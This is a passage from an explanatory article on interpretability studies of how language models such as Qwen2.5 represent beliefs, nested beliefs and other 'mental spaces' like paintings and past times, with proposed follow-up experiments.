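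The location of the directions is more reassuring. Makelov and colleagues found the problem inside the steps that process each token separately within a layer. They argue that it is less likely in the activations passed from one layer to the next, where Steele and colleagues searched. The router's success across different objects, colours and verbs also counts in its favour, because an accidental effect would be less likely to carry over.

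Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) give a more general warning in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a search that may transform the activations in any way can match any network to any algorithm. In practice, they also perfectly matched an algorithm for a task to Pythia models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana".

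The proof does not apply to Steele and colleagues' search, which can only pick out straight directions. When Sutter and colleagues restricted their search in the same way, the match improved during training roughly as the model got better at the task. The match was sometimes better than the model's accuracy, so the search may have learned part of the task itself. In another test, the match failed on names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new wording is therefore an important check, but Steele and colleagues ran it for the router on only one belief model.

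### What Ben thinks Anna believes

The slot and router might also explain how models handle a belief about a belief. In one set of stories, Anna has a false belief about the colour of a cup, Ben knows the truth, and the question is what Ben thinks Anna believes. Models without instruction training failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters when they had to complete the sentence, usually by giving the cup's real colour. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% without instruction training and 94% with it.

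The untrained model's accuracy rose to 99% when the prompt told it to work out Anna's belief first and then Ben's view of it, so its low score did not mean that it lacked the ability. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 100% with this prompt.

In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, directions that controlled answers about Anna's belief transferred to answers about Ben's view of it at 0.90, and transfer from Ben's view to Anna's belief was 1.00. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same slot for both. But in stories like these, both questions have the same answer. If Anna thinks the cup is blue and Ben knows she thinks so, a model can ignore Ben and answer "blue" to both.

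*Beyond Belief Nesting* found this problem in many tests of nested beliefs. In one of them, Hi-ToM, the right answer to two-thirds of the second-order questions was also the answer to a simpler question or the object's real location. On harder questions, in which each level of belief depended on a different event, four frontier models from 2026 averaged 73.5% on beliefs about the facts and 44.6% on beliefs about beliefs when they answered directly. The best of them, GPT-6 Sol, scored 92% and 62%. The near-perfect scores on Anna and Ben therefore don't show that models can keep two levels of belief apart.

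A further experiment on the routers, using stories about deception with three colours, did separate the levels. For example, the cup is red, Anna thinks it is blue, and she has misled Ben into thinking she believes it is green. In Qwen2.5-14B, the directions that selected Ben's view of Anna's belief did not select her actual belief, and vice versa. The transfer scores were 0.00 both ways.

The result with three colours is the study's best evidence that a model does more than rule out the real colour. The basic texts mention only two colours, so a router for belief could mean "the colour that isn't real". With three, ruling out red leaves both blue and green, so the model has to choose between them. But only one model answered questions about these stories well enough to study, and Steele and colleagues describe their results on nested beliefs as preliminary.

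### Two people who disagree

None of these experiments has Anna and Ben hold different beliefs about the same cup. The main texts include only one person's belief and the facts. The stories about inferred beliefs have two painters, but only one person whose belief matters. The stories about deception have two people, but the two questions are about what Anna believes and what Ben thinks she believes.

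Steele's *Mental Spaces Corpus* (2026), a public collection of texts based on the experiments, has the same gap. Its description lists beliefs that differ from reality, nested beliefs, pictures within pictures and scenes with two objects, but no two people who disagree about one object. (The collection is not the exact set of texts that the researchers used.)

The nearest case in the companion paper involves one person's beliefs at two times. When Alice used to believe the cup was blue and now believes it is red, models used separate routers for her past and present beliefs, with transfer scores of 0.00 in both directions. The colours again shared a slot. This shows that a model can keep two beliefs about one object apart, but here both beliefs belong to the same person.

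When a text has only one believer, a router that retrieves Anna's belief gives the same answers as one that retrieves a belief regardless of whose it is. The difference matters because a router triggered by "thinks", whatever the name, could explain why OLMo 2 favoured the garage in Rivière and colleagues' study even for Marta, who had moved the wine herself. This is a guess, since nobody has looked for the router in those passages.

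In the lookback experiments, changing a character's ordering ID changed whose information the model looked up, which suggests how a model could include the name. Perhaps the router selects belief over reality and the ordering ID selects the person. Steele and colleagues think the lookback and the router are two stages of one process.

A text with two believers would test this: "Anna believes the cup is blue. Ben believes the cup is green. In reality it is red." Researchers could take the router from a question about the second believer in another text and copy it into a question about Anna's belief. The answer should change from blue to green if the router includes the person, and stay blue if it only selects belief over reality. They would have to vary who comes first in both texts, since the router might otherwise only be selecting the second sentence.

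The results support the claim that models can keep what someone believes apart from what is true. Until someone runs this test, it is less clear whether the same mechanism keeps what Anna believes apart from what Ben believes.

### Paintings, dreams and yesterday

A cup can be red in reality and blue in a painting, in a dream or in the past. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called each of these contexts a "mental space" and argued that people build them all in the same way. Formal theories of meaning usually treat them separately, because different inferences are valid in each. In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues tested whether a language model uses one mechanism for all of them.

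The researchers found directions that selected the colour in one kind of space, such as a hypothetical situation, and tested them on the others, including beliefs. Transfer scores averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. The researchers had set 0.70 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism, so Qwen and Falcon only just met it, and some individual runs fell short. Directions found with paintings transferred less well to other spaces.

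Belief did not stand out from the other kinds of space. Kinds with similar meanings, such as "yesterday" and "in the past", had more in common with each other than with the rest, but belief differed no more from hypothetical situations than from any other kind.

These models are also smaller than the ones in the main belief experiments. In the belief paper, models with about 3 billion parameters could not reliably keep a belief separate from a conflicting fact. The evidence that belief shares a router with fiction and time therefore comes from models that were still poor at false beliefs. Larger models might have developed a more specialised mechanism for belief.

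If the result holds for larger models, the router is not specific to belief. Zaitchik's photograph test illustrates that a picture can be out of date without anyone having a false belief. A model that answers "blue" about Anna the same way it does about a painting has kept track of what is true in some context, but it may not represent that context as someone's mind.

The models may still understand belief. People may also use one general ability to think about pictures, the past and other minds, and add what they know about each. For example, they know that what Anna thinks depends on what she sees, unlike the contents of a painting. The models followed this rule when they inferred beliefs, so the step most specific to belief is probably the one that works out the colour from what she saw. The researchers have not yet found that step in the activations.

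The companion paper also has evidence on whether models use an attributed belief in further inference. In one experiment, the prompt gave a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Directions that completely changed which colour Qwen2.5-3B reported had no effect on whom it gave the object to. Other directions changed the recipient every time but the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clear in Falcon3-3B, where the directions for the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time.

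So a model may report one value while it reasons from another. If that happens with beliefs, changing the model's answer about what Anna thinks would not show that its prediction of what she will do has changed too. The main belief experiments asked only for the colour. A further experiment could add a character who wants a blue cup and will pick up whichever one she thinks is blue, and test whether the same directions change the model's answers about both her belief and her action.

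None of the texts in either paper describes one thing in two ways, as the story about the ball and the rattle does. The finding that belief has no special place among the spaces therefore doesn't show that models ignore how a believer thinks of an object. In Fauconnier's theory, the problem of two descriptions also arises outside belief. Someone can describe a woman in a portrait by who she is in real life or by who she is in the picture, and the listener has to work out which the speaker means. A test could use sentences about beliefs and sentences about pictures, and check whether a model treats Susi's rattle as it treats the woman in the portrait.
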